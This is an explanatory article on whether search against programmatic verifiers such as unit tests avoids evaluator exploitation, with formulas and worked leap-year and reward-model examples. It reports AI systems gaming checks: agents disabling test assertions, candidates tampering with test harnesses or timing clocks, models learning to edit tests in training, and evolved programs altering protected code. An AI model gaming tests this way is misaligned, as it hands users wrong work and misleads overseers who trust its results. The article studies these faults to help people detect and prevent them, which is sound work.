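# Does searching against programmatic verifiers escape evaluator exploitation?

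## What is a verifier, and what counts as exploiting one?

Inference-time search can improve a language model's answers without changing the model. A *generator*, which is a model or program, proposes candidate solutions, and a *verifier* accepts, rejects or scores them. *Search* means producing many candidates, independently or by building on earlier ones, and keeping those the verifier accepts or scores highest. The result depends heavily on the verifier. A generator that solves a problem once in a thousand tries is nearly useless alone, but with a verifier that recognises the correct solution, it can solve the problem in about a thousand tries.

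Some verifiers are neural networks. A learned reward model, for example, is a network trained, often on human ratings, to predict how good a candidate is. Its predictions contain errors, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies how just picking the best-scoring of N answers can exploit those errors. A *programmatic verifier* is an ordinary program with fixed rules, and engineers often consider it immune to this kind of exploitation.

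Most programmatic verifiers are unit tests, exact-answer checks, numerical scorers or proof checkers. Unit tests run a candidate program on chosen inputs and compare each output with an expected one, using software called a *test harness* to run the tests and report the results. An exact-answer check compares a final answer with an answer key or tests whether it satisfies the conditions of the puzzle. A numerical scorer returns a number instead of a verdict, such as the speed of a program or the size of a geometric packing. The AI researcher Jason Wei (in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*) gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons, the sort of problem that Google's AlphaEvolve system tackles by guess-and-check. Proof checkers are part of proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle and Coq, which let people write mathematics in a language precise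 enough for a machine to follow. According to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), these assistants "deterministically accept or reject proof objects".

### Two errors with unequal costs

A *false acceptance*, which much of the literature calls a false positive, is a wrong candidate that the verifier accepts. A *false rejection* is a correct candidate that it rejects. A verifier is *sound* if it accepts no wrong candidate, whatever the search proposes. A sound verifier can still reject correct candidates, and one that rejects everything is sound but useless.

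The simplest search draws candidates one at a time and stops at the first one the verifier accepts. If the verifier rejects a correct candidate, the search draws again and eventually another correct one gets through, so the error only adds computing time. If the verifier accepts a wrong candidate, the search stops and returns it. Continuing wouldn't help, because later acceptances come from the same verifier and look the same. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) use this asymmetry to argue that false acceptances limit the success rate however much computing is available, and they give a short formula for the limit. They add that a verifier might conceivably reject *every* correct solution, in which case drawing more candidates wouldn't help either, but they are unsure whether this happens in practice.

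People who build search systems already design around the difference between false acceptances and false rejections. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes NVIDIA's system for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose verifier is a panel of language models rather than a program. The panel accepted a proof only if all sixteen judgements gave it full marks. On an audit set of 300 proofs, which the team had weighted towards difficult ones, this rule accepted 1.1% of the wrong proofs and rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. Allowing two dissenting judgements cut false rejections to 59.4% but raised false acceptances to 17.0%. The team kept the strict rule because a false acceptance ends the search, while a false rejection only delays it. The system reached the gold-medal threshold in 2026.

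The asymmetry holds for complete candidates but can reverse when a verifier judges partial ones, as in a tree search that abandons any branch the verifier rejects. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) shows formally that one wrong rejection in such a search can cut off the path to the solution, while wrongly keeping a dead branch adds only a bounded amount of extra search.

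### A leap-year function and three bad candidates

Suppose someone wants a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. According to the U.S. Naval Observatory's *Leap Years*, years divisible by 4 are leap years, except for century years not divisible by 400. So 1900 is not a leap year and 2000 is. The verifier consists of three unit tests, which check that the function returns true for 2000, false for 2023 and true for 2024.

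The search proposes "return true if the year is divisible by 4". This passes the tests but is wrong for 1900. The tests include 2000, which is a century year, but the crude rule and the real one agree on it. The crude rule is wrong for only 3 years in every 400, so a hundred test years picked at random would miss the fault nearly half the time. Real software has made the same mistake. According to Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year*, the Lotus 1-2-3 spreadsheet treated 1900 as a leap year, and Excel adopted the same assumption.

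Another candidate is "return true if the year is 2000 or 2024". This is *special-casing*, which means returning the expected outputs for the tested inputs without solving the general task. It also passes, but it is wrong for 95 of the 400 years from 2000 to 2399.

The last candidate contains no calendar logic. Its code interferes with the test run so that the harness reports three passes whatever the function returns.

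The verifier accepts a wrong function in all three cases, but not always for the same reason. "Divisible by 4" and the special-cased function pass because of a *specification gap*, a difference between what the verifier checks and what people wanted. The harness ran and compared the answers properly, and the answers for those three years were right.

A verifier can also fail because someone implemented the check incorrectly. Suppose an engineer notices the gap, adds a test for 1900, and copies the expected answer from Excel. Testing 1900 is the right idea, but the stored answer is wrong because Excel treats 1900 as a leap year. The verifier now accepts "divisible by 4" and rejects the correct function no matter how many times the search samples it. One wrong stored answer is enough to produce the hopeless case that Stroebl and colleagues mention.

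The candidate that interferes with the run succeeds because its code shares an environment with the checker and can alter it. Testing more years would not stop it, and neither would correct expected answers. Numerical scorers can have this weakness too. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a benchmark for fast graphics-chip code whose scorer read a clock that the candidate's code could change, which allowed a completely unoptimised program to register an infinite speed-up.

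The distinction matters when repairing a verifier, because each fault needs its own remedy. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for long programming projects, uses several remedies. It grades the candidate on altered versions of public tests, with expected outputs the candidate has never seen, which defeats special-casing. It gives no credit if fewer tests run than the test group declares. It runs the candidate's code under an account that can neither read the expected outputs nor write the reward, then shuts down the candidate's processes before scoring.

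### Exploitation without intent

A generator can exploit a verifier without knowing what the test looks like, although words like "gaming" suggest otherwise. It may propose "divisible by 4" because it reproduced the rule incompletely, and the search keeps that answer because it passed.

The clearest evidence comes from evolutionary computation, where programs mutate at random, the better scorers survive, and nothing in the system has any idea what a test is. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects anecdotes from that field, and they fall into the same three places. GenProg, a program that repairs buggy code by evolving it, once had to fix a sorting routine whose tests measured only whether the output was in order; it evolved a version that always returned an empty list, which is never out of order. In simulations by Karl Sims, virtual creatures evolved to swim, and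 the simulator's crude arithmetic accumulated errors during fast motion. Creatures that twitched small body parts quickly got free energy from those errors and reached impossible speeds. In another experiment one candidate deleted the files that held the target outputs, after which it and all its peers received perfect scores. (That last case mixes two faults, since someone had also written the scoring function so that missing files earned full marks.)

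*Evaluator exploitation* therefore means that a search ends on a candidate that the verifier accepts because of a fault in the verifier, and not because the candidate solves the task. The definition does not depend on motive. Evaluators at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, take a similar view of cheating on benchmarks. They argue that a measurement's validity is threatened when the evaluator's intent is violated, whatever the model intended. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, instead reserves "reward hacking" for false acceptances that an agent actively brings about, and treats those that come from thin tests as passive. That division is sensible for monitoring an agent's behaviour, but it makes no difference to the person who receives the leap-year function, which is wrong about 1900 either way.

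Solution contamination, in which a model finds the answer somewhere it should not have looked, falls outside the definition. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, distinguished it from "grader gaming" when they searched the logs of the Center's own tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, agents passed by disabling assertions in at least 0.2% of logs and by looking up a newer version of the code in at least 0.1%. On an internal security benchmark, crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability accounted for at least 4.8%. Copying a bug fix from a newer version spoils a measurement of skill, but the fix is usually good, so the verifier usually hasn't made a false acceptance.

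### One bad answer, or a habit

Search doesn't change the generator, so if a search over leap-year functions ends on the special-cased one, the result is one bad function, and the next task starts from the same model. In reinforcement learning, each time the verifier accepts an output, training makes similar outputs more likely, including on other tasks, so the model can learn to use an exploit repeatedly.

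*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect with a game in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model can edit both the file that holds its solution and the file that holds the test. The researchers rewarded it whenever the test passed (the proxy reward) and kept a separate record, which it could not alter, of whether the expression was right (the true reward). Only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to exploit the test. The researchers then repeated the training on the others after first fine-tuning them on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, which had cheated in 1.2% of them. Several now learned the exploit within 100 training steps, two of them ended with exploitation rates above 96%, and the habit carried over to ordinary coding problems. Llama 3.1 8B still stayed near zero.

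The stronger model occasionally cheated when it could not find a solution. The researchers, following common practice, had kept every example that passed the test, and because the test was a faulty verifier, some of these exploits ended up in the data. Training on that data gave the resulting model a tendency to cheat.

An exploit found during search doesn't change the model's weights, but it may still carry over to other tasks through the rest of the system. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models until they exploited their tests, then showed the resulting code to other models, without retraining them, as reference material for different tasks. With ten such references, confirmed exploits made up 84.9% of the submissions from Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.4% of those from GPT-5.5. Exploits could spread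 in a similar way in a search that builds on a shared pool of earlier candidates, although models evidently differ a great deal in whether they pick them up.

### Why people trust fixed rules

Confidence in programmatic verifiers is not naive, despite all those ways to fail. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states the optimistic claim most plainly: a deterministic program has replaced the learned model, so there is no reward-model error left to exploit. The guide concedes that solutions can still pass without being correct, as when tests are weak. That is a large concession, but programmatic verifiers have real advantages. Anyone can read the rules, find the gap and close it, as the engineer should have done with a correct answer for 1900. In the evolutionary program-repair cases, the experimenters eventually got working programs this way, by patching the score or forbidding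 certain behaviour. The verdict is also repeatable, at least where the check does not depend on timing, so people can rerun a suspicious acceptance and examine it.

Verifying a solution can also be simpler than finding one. Wei points out that a Sudoku takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check, and he expects AI to solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, connects this idea to the P versus NP question, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. He also notes a limit to the asymmetry: producing a solution proves that one exists, but proving that none exists is harder unless someone can supply a certificate of that too.

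Software is mostly among the harder things to verify. A function is right for every year only if no counterexample exists, and even three thousand tests can miss one. This is partly why *The Verification Horizon* reports that, for coding agents, candidates are becoming easier to produce than to check, a reversal of the old intuition. The paper also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide for every possible candidate whether that candidate behaves as intended.

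Proof checkers get around the theorem by requiring each candidate to include a proof. Finding the proof may take months and involve any method, but the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from the ones before. A fairly small program can do this, though bugs in that program could still undermine the result. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) calls the resulting signals "unusually clean", but warns that models can pass by writing weak or vacuous specifications. For example, a checker would accept a valid proof that the leap-year function returns either true or false for every year, a specification that both the real rule and "divisible by 4" satisfy.

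## What does more search do when a verifier accepts some wrong answers?

Few verifiers are as strict as a proof checker. For the rest, a short calculation shows how far wider search can go.

On a single task, each candidate has probability p of being correct, and the verifier accepts a correct candidate with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. Unit tests normally give the same verdict on a candidate every time, so the randomness comes from which candidates the generator produces. In the leap-year example, f is the share of the generator's wrong functions that give the right answers for 2000, 2023 and 2024.

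The verifier accepts any given candidate with probability s = a + f(1 − p), where a = tp is the part that comes from correct candidates. Now let the search draw candidates independently and stop at the first acceptance. It succeeds on draw number k if the verifier rejects the first k − 1 candidates and then accepts a correct one, which has probability (1 − s)^(k − 1) times a. Adding these up for k from 1 to N gives the chance of success within N draws:

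success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. Drawing more candidates doesn't change it, so it is the *precision ceiling* of the procedure. The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate within N draws, which approaches 1 as N grows.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the same formula for a search that draws all N candidates and then picks an accepted one at random, which is like shuffling the candidates and taking the first that passes. A search that picks the highest-scoring candidate follows a different rule, which matters most for learned reward models. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) arrives at the same limit and subtracts the generator's unaided accuracy to get the most that a verifier can add through this kind of search.

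### An easy task and a hard one

Suppose the verifier accepts every correct candidate (t = 1) and only one wrong candidate in a hundred (f = 0.01). We can compare how it performs on an easy task, where half of all candidates are correct, and on a hard task, where one in a thousand is.

| Candidates drawn | Easy task: success | Hard task: success | Hard task: wrong answer returned | Hard task with a sound verifier: success |
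|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 6.1% | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.0% | 9.1% | 90.9% | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 9.1% | 90.9% | over 99.9% |

On the easy task the ceiling is 99%, and ten candidates nearly reach it. On the hard task the ceiling is 9.1%. About one draw in a thousand is correct, but about one in a hundred is wrong and still passes, so the search finds roughly ten passing wrong answers for every correct one. With a sound verifier (f = 0), the ceiling is 100%, though approaching it may take many candidates.

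Before verification, the odds that a candidate is correct are p to 1 − p. Acceptance multiplies those odds by t/f, which here is 100. Odds of 1 to 1 become 100 to 1, but odds of 1 to 999 become only 100 to 999. So the same verifier can be excellent on an easy task and nearly useless on a hard one, where people most want search to help, because most of the candidates it accepts there are wrong. To reach a 90% ceiling on the hard task, the verifier would have to accept only about one in 9,000 wrong candidates.

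When a verifier accepts some wrong candidates, rejecting correct ones slows the search and also makes it more likely to end with a wrong answer, because each false rejection gives a wrong candidate another chance to pass. If the verifier in the example rejected half of all correct candidates, the ceiling on the hard task would fall from 9.1% to 4.8%.

Stroebl and colleagues conclude that a weak model can't catch up with a strong one by resampling if the strong model's accuracy on a single try exceeds the weak model's ceiling. On the hard task, a model that succeeded one time in ten with no verifier would beat unlimited search with the weaker model.

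These effects are not visible in the success rate at small budgets. After ten draws, the faulty verifier and the sound one both give about 1% success. Iyengar shows that the difference in success can never exceed N times the average f, so a short trial can make a flawed verifier look sound. But the ten-draw search on the hard task already returns a wrong answer 9.5% of the time.

### When a wrong answer costs something

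In the formula, success never falls as N grows, because returning a wrong answer and returning nothing count as the same failure. For many purposes, a wrong answer is worse. People may deploy a buggy program that passed its tests, but if the search returns nothing, they at least know the problem is still open.

Stroebl and colleagues therefore charge the search for each wrong answer it returns. Let a correct answer be worth 1, a wrong one cost c, and no answer count as 0. The expected value on one task after N draws is then

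value = ((a − c f(1 − p))/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Only the second factor depends on N, and it rises with N. So on a single task, the expected value always rises with N or always falls, depending on the sign of the first factor. Search has positive expected value if the precision ceiling is above c/(1 + c), which is 50% when a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, and 80% when it loses four times as much. Otherwise the best number of samples is zero.

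The best number of samples is finite and above zero when a batch contains both sorts of task and nobody knows which is which. With equal shares of the easy and hard tasks above and c = 1, the mean value is 0.24 after one sample and peaks at about 0.46 after six. It falls to 0.22 after a hundred samples and eventually settles near 0.08. This calculation subtracts nothing for the sampling itself.

More search stops helping after six draws. Another draw only matters on tasks where the verifier has rejected every answer so far. After five rejections, only 3% of the easy tasks are still open, compared with 95% of the hard ones, so an open task has a 97% chance of being hard. The sixth draw still gains slightly more on the remaining easy tasks than it loses on the hard ones, but the seventh loses more than it gains.

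Stroebl and colleagues noticed that the share of accepted answers that were wrong grew with the number of attempts. This surprised them at first, since each attempt is independent of the last. They then built a model in which each rejection raises the probability that the task is hard. In their experiments on short Python problems, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for four language models when the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the reward for a right one.

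Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same drift in mathematics while selecting training data rather than answering questions. They grouped problems by how many attempts the model needed before the verifier accepted one, then had human experts recheck a sample of the accepted solutions. The experts judged 28% to be false acceptances when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Some of these solutions may have a matching final answer but broken reasoning, so the figures may overstate the rate of wrong final answers. Two language models that rechecked the same solutions gave much lower false-acceptance rates, between 7% and 24%.

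They also prove that this trend must occur if f is the same for every problem and nothing else is known about p. The probability that an answer first passing on attempt N is a false acceptance then rises with N and approaches 1. They acknowledge that a constant f is a strong assumption.

### Tasks differ in their faults too

Verifiers tend to be faulty in some places and sound in others, and an average f doesn't show this. For example, the tests for one function may be thorough while the tests for the next miss an entire class of inputs. Iyengar ran about 80,000 programs for CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, against the problems' public tests and then their full tests. On most problems no wrong program passed the public tests, but on a few problems many did.

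Suppose there are two hard tasks, both with p = 0.001. One has a sound verifier (f = 0) and the other has f = 0.02, so the average f is 0.01, as before. Putting that average into the formula predicts a ceiling of 9.1%, but the real ceilings are 100% and 4.8%, which average to 52%. At a hundred samples, the real average success rate is 6.9%, close to the 6.1% the formula predicts. The gap grows with more samples because the search with the sound verifier can still find a correct solution, while the other search has usually already stopped at a wrong one.

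Iyengar works out what this does to the shape of the curve. If f is at least some fixed value on every task, success approaches its ceiling exponentially fast. With a minimum of 0.01, at most 1% of the eventual success is left to gain after 459 samples, however hard the tasks are. If instead some tasks have f very close to zero, the guarantee weakens to a power of N, and success may keep creeping upwards for thousands of samples. (This is only an upper bound on the remaining gain, and the true curve can flatten sooner.)

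A success rate that is still rising with more search is poor evidence that the verifier is sound. It may be rising on tasks with good tests, while search on the other tasks has already stopped at wrong answers that the verifier accepted.

The same warning applies to p. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, *coverage*, the chance of at least one correct answer in ten tries, would be 96%. Iyengar calculates 61% coverage from the measured rates for each problem. The figure is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

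### Redrawing does not average the errors out

Repeating a measurement helps when its errors are random, but a deterministic test suite returns the same result every time. Iyengar includes this as the extreme case of repeated checks. If each candidate either always passes or always fails, a majority vote over any number of runs has the same t and f as one run.

Drawing new candidates doesn't cancel the errors either, because every candidate for a task faces the same fault. If "divisible by 4" is the generator's usual mistake, f on the leap-year task may be close to 1, and the hundredth candidate with that mistake will pass the verifier just as the first did.

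Learned verifiers can vary from one run to the next, so repeating their evaluations helps. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that averaging sixteen evaluations instead of using one raised a model-based verifier's accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. The paper notes that averaging reduces variance but not bias.

Iyengar shows that the bias can cancel the benefit of repeated checks. On MATH-500, another set of competition problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one made the judges accept wrong answers 5.2% more often and correct ones only 2.6% more often, so it brought essentially no improvement. Repeated checks raise the ceiling only if they reduce the ratio of f to t. They did so on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where success at 64 candidates rose by 4.8 points.

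### A better generator can face a worse verifier

The value of f depends on the generator as well as the verifier, because f is the chance that the verifier accepts one of that generator's mistakes. Iyengar measured f for 17 models on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, using the original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests as the truth. It rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, the weakest model, to 31% for GPT-4o. One plausible explanation is that a weak model's wrong programs are obviously broken, while a strong model's are nearly right and fail only on cases the original tests leave out.

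The strong model's accepted programs can still be correct more often than the weak model's. Suppose the weak model is correct on 10% of tries and the strong one on 90%, with those values of f. Then 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are correct, and 97% of the strong model's. The strong model's higher success rate more than makes up for the tests catching a smaller share of its mistakes.

A team that measured f = 0.015 with a small model and then switched to a better one would expect the tests to reject nearly all wrong programs, but they would reject only about two thirds. On the hardest tasks, the better model's p is still tiny, so it doesn't make up for the higher f. The team would have to measure f again each time it changed the generator, and changing the search method can also change f.

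### When the search learns from its scores

So far, the candidates have been independent. Evolutionary search instead keeps the better-scoring candidates and has the generator modify them, and tree search continues more often from partial solutions that look promising. p and f change during both kinds of search.

Keeping partial progress can help a lot. Suppose a correct solution requires three changes, each with a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a new candidate, while one candidate in a hundred exploits a loophole. An independent draw must get all three changes at once, so p is 0.001 and the chance of ending with a correct solution is again at most 9.1%. If the scorer rewards each change separately, a search that keeps its progress reaches the correct solution before the loophole 75% of the time.

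Partial credit can instead reward progress towards the loophole. Suppose the loophole takes two changes, each with a one-in-ten chance and each raising the score, while the correct solution has to appear whole. Independent draws still produce the loophole once in a hundred tries and the solution once in a thousand. But the adaptive search now moves towards the loophole and finds the correct solution first only 2% of the time. The search favors a wrong candidate that is easier to reach than a right one, even if that candidate is rare among random draws.

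In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) used evolutionary search to pack 26 circles into a unit square with the largest possible sum of radii. The best human result is 2.634. When the stronger of their two models ran without a check for exploits, the top recorded score was above ten billion.

Their search kept several separate populations of at most five programs each, and 70% of the time it chose the program to modify from the top fifth of a population, which is just the best program. At intervals it copied the best programs into neighbouring populations. A single program with an absurd score could therefore become the parent of most later candidates.

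They added a second AI agent that reviewed each candidate and removed suspected exploits before the search could build new candidates from them. It removed 7.8% of the stronger model's candidates in one configuration and 16.6% in another, and none of the weaker model's. They conclude that more capable models need this protection more, though they ran each configuration only twice, on one problem.

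Their results are less clear about whether exploits ruin the search itself. They say that removing exploits improved it, but once they discarded impossible scores, the best valid score from the runs without the reviewer was 2.63599, the same as the best from the runs with it. So the unprotected search did find an excellent packing, though it would have returned an exploit instead because the exploit scored higher. The impossible scores made these exploits easy to spot, but an exploit that scored 2.64 would have been much harder to notice.

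More search can also replace a good solution with one that exploits the verifier. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes evolving programs that decide which parts of a text a language model should keep in its limited working memory. The evaluator didn't check that a program kept the permitted number of items, and the search exploited the omission. In another run, the best program at iteration 1,073 was legitimate, but the search didn't retain it. By iteration 1,264, the search had moved to a program that altered code it was supposed to leave alone. The researchers reported the earlier program instead.

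*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes a critique agent that looks for common exploits in the scoring function before the search starts. The agent caught many, but exploits still commonly emerged during the runs. One user's search created a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant.

Restricting what a candidate may change also helps limit exploits. In *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a paper on using AI to improve computer systems, exploits were more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite whole files than when it could only make limited edits. One rewritten program bypassed a memory limit by catching the error that should have stopped it and continuing to run.

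### Choosing a budget from a pilot

If the best number of samples depends on p, t and f, and these vary by task, people can try to measure them before using much of their budget. Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, does this with a small labelled pilot. Someone draws candidates, typically 8 to 64, on each of a set of practice tasks and records whether the verifier accepted each one and whether it was correct. SPLIT uses these records to estimate how p, t and f vary across tasks. It then predicts the success rate of each option within the budget, such as how many samples to draw and from which models, and chooses the best.

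The estimation has to share information between tasks because the pilot is so small. With f = 0.01, there is a 72% chance that the verifier accepts none of 32 wrong candidates, so a faulty verifier can easily look sound on a single task.

Iyengar fitted the planner to half the tasks and tested it on the other half. Across seven benchmarks it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short on at least one benchmark. The gain was smaller with real unit tests. On CodeContests, SPLIT fell 0.62 points short of the best choice and always using the strongest model fell 0.94 short, a difference that could easily be chance.

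It does this well even though its predictions are not especially accurate. On CodeContests, its largest errors in predicting the success rate averaged 3 to 9 points, depending on the budget. But most of the error was common to all the options, so it still ranked them nearly correctly.

SPLIT can also predict when adding a second model is worthwhile. Models tend to fail on the same problems, so the benefit is usually smaller than it would be if their failures were independent. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on MATH, the predicted gain in success rate was 5 points assuming independent failures and 2.4 points using the planner. The actual gain was 1.6 points.

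The planner maximises success and treats a wrong answer as no worse than no answer, so on the mixture of easy and hard tasks above it would keep drawing past six samples for as long as the budget allowed. This seems fixable, since the pilot already contains the rates needed for a calculation that penalises wrong answers, and someone would only have to decide how large the penalty should be.

Other limitations are harder to remove. The formula assumes that candidates are independent given the task, and Iyengar warns that near-duplicate answers could bias the predictions, especially at large N. Evolutionary search violates this assumption by design. The pilot must also resemble what people will run. When Iyengar used the oldest of 175 coding systems as a small pilot to predict how many software bugs the later ones would fix, every forecasting method's prediction was far too low.

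The pilot's labels also have to come from something more reliable than the verifier under study. For CodeContests, that was the full set of tests. A wrong program that also passes the full set is labeled correct, which makes the estimate of f too low.

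## How does search against a learned reward model differ?

The formula in the last section applies to verifiers that accept or reject. A learned reward model returns a number, and the usual way to search against one is *best-of-N*, in which the generator produces N candidates and the search returns the one the reward model scores highest. There is no passing score at which to stop, and a larger N selects a candidate from higher in the range of scores. Wider search therefore helps only if the highest-scoring candidates are mostly correct.

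### Picking the highest score

Divide the scores into bands from lowest to highest. Let R_b be the share of the generator's candidates that score in band b or lower, and let q_b be the share of candidates within band b that are correct. All N candidates fall in band b or lower with probability R_b^N, so the best of them falls exactly in band b with probability R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N. Iyengar adds this up over all the bands, breaking ties at random:

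success = Σ (R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N) × q_b

As N grows, the selected candidate is increasingly likely to come from the highest score band the generator ever reaches, so the success rate approaches the share of correct candidates in that band. The reliability of scores in lower bands stops mattering.

If the scores vary continuously, the same reasoning gives

success = N × p × E[H(Y)^(N − 1)]

Here p is again the chance that a candidate is correct, Y is the score of a randomly drawn correct candidate, H(y) is the share of all candidates that score below y, and E is the average over Y. Search returns a correct candidate when any one of the N candidates is correct and the other N − 1 all score lower. As N grows, the limit is now the share of correct candidates among those scoring close to the maximum, provided that this share converges.

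Suppose a reward model gives low scores to 70% of candidates, and 30% of those are correct. It gives good scores to 29%, and 90% of those are correct. The remaining 1% get the highest scores, mostly because they contain something that wrongly raises their score, and only 10% of them are correct. The table compares two ways of using these scores.

| Candidates drawn | Return the highest score: success | Stop at the first good or very high score: success |
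|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.2% | 26.2% |
| 10 | 80.7% | 84.9% |
| 100 | 39.3% | 87.3% |
| 1,000 | 10.0% | 87.3% |

Both columns use the same reward model. Search that returns the highest-scoring candidate does best at about nine draws and then gets worse, because a batch of a hundred has a 63% chance of containing at least one of the rare top scorers, which the search then returns. Search that stops at the first good score returns one of those candidates only as often as they occur among the candidates it would accept, which is one time in thirty.

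A pass/fail verifier is the two-band case. The upper band's term in the sum is the formula from the last section, and its q is the precision ceiling. Every accepted candidate is in the upper band, so wider search can't reach a higher one.

This also means the search can stop at the first candidate that passes. Iyengar simulated this on CodeContests and got about the same success rate as using the whole budget, with 5% to 25% less compute. Using the saved compute on unsolved tasks raised the success rate by 0.56 points. A best-of-N search has no such stopping point, since the next candidate might always score higher.

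*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* describes four ways true quality can change as selection gets stronger. It can rise and then fall (as in the table), improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. In the example, success would have kept rising with N if 95% of the top scorers had been correct.

### Measurements of the rise and fall

The best-known early study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Having people rate enough answers to measure the decline in true quality would be expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's labels, then optimised against the proxies. Optimising too hard against a proxy eventually lowered the gold score, both with best-of-N and with reinforcement learning. The curves changed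 smoothly enough with the size of the proxy that the researchers could predict them.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the effect on questions with known answers. They drew up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and used a small reward model to choose one. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. It fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on MATH-500, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell with two other reward models.

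In one of their examples, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The question asks for the difference between Raymond and David, which is 100 pounds. The reward model's top-ranked answer out of 1,000 set out numbered steps and defined its variables, but it halved David's 100 pounds instead of Sarah's 400 and arrived at 50. On another question, a short correct answer ranked 976th.

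Their remedy trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. If the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unlike those the reward model can score reliably, so the method lowers the answer's score. On GSM8K, this raised peak accuracy to 82.6%, and accuracy was still 81.1% with 512 answers. It worked less well on BIG-Bench Hard, where accuracy fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. Ignoring the reward model's scores and choosing the most familiar-looking answer gave 22.1% there, so using the scores made selection worse on those tasks.

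In Iyengar's data, selection can lag far behind generation. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, coverage reaches 98% with enough samples, but majority voting, which returns the most common final answer, stays near 43%. If the model's most likely answer to a problem is wrong, more samples only make majority voting more certain to choose it.

Learned verifiers did better than this on only some questions. With answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, selection by language-model judges got about 81% on MATH-500. Weaver, a system that combines several weak verifiers into one score, got between 86% and 93% with 4 to 64 candidates. But on GPQA, Weaver's top-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, worse than using a single judge call per answer (46% to 49%).

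Highest-score selection can also beat a pass mark. On SWE-bench Verified, a language model estimated the probability that each proposed software fix was right. With two or more attempts, returning the fix with the highest estimate beat every pass mark Iyengar tried, and it was 4.4 points ahead at sixteen attempts. But sixteen attempts is a short search, and in the worked example highest-score selection has lost only about three points from its peak by then.

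It's hard to predict when a decline will start, because that depends on rare scores that a small pilot may miss. Iyengar tried to forecast success on the software fixes from six attempts per bug. Changing the assumed distribution of extreme scores moved the forecast from about 5 points too high to about 7 points too low.

### How much do the two kinds of verifier really differ?

People usually give several reasons for trusting programs over reward models, and the evidence for them is uneven.

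One difference is where the errors lie. A reward model learns from typical answers, and Yu and colleagues argue that it goes wrong on atypical ones, which a wider search finds more often. They consider it intractable to list every way of fooling a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, argues more cautiously that a larger N may make the model's errors easier to find. A program's errors, on this view, are confined to particular gaps, such as the missing test for 1900.

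The evidence about reward models is fairly good, since penalising unfamiliar answers improved accuracy at 512 samples on all three benchmarks. The claim about programs rests more on argument than on evidence. A single gap in a verifier can admit an unlimited number of wrong programs, so "confined" means only that the gap can be described briefly, and a search may still exploit it often.

Another reason is that people can read a program and repair it. A reward model that favours numbered steps has no line of code to fix. Its owners can retrain it or lower the scores of unfamiliar answers, but the results above suggest that lowering scores is only a partial remedy. Even with a program, the search may find a gap before a person does.

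Repeatability does little to distinguish programmatic verifiers from learned reward models. A reward model with fixed weights gives practically the same score each time it evaluates the same answer, unlike a language-model judge that samples its responses.

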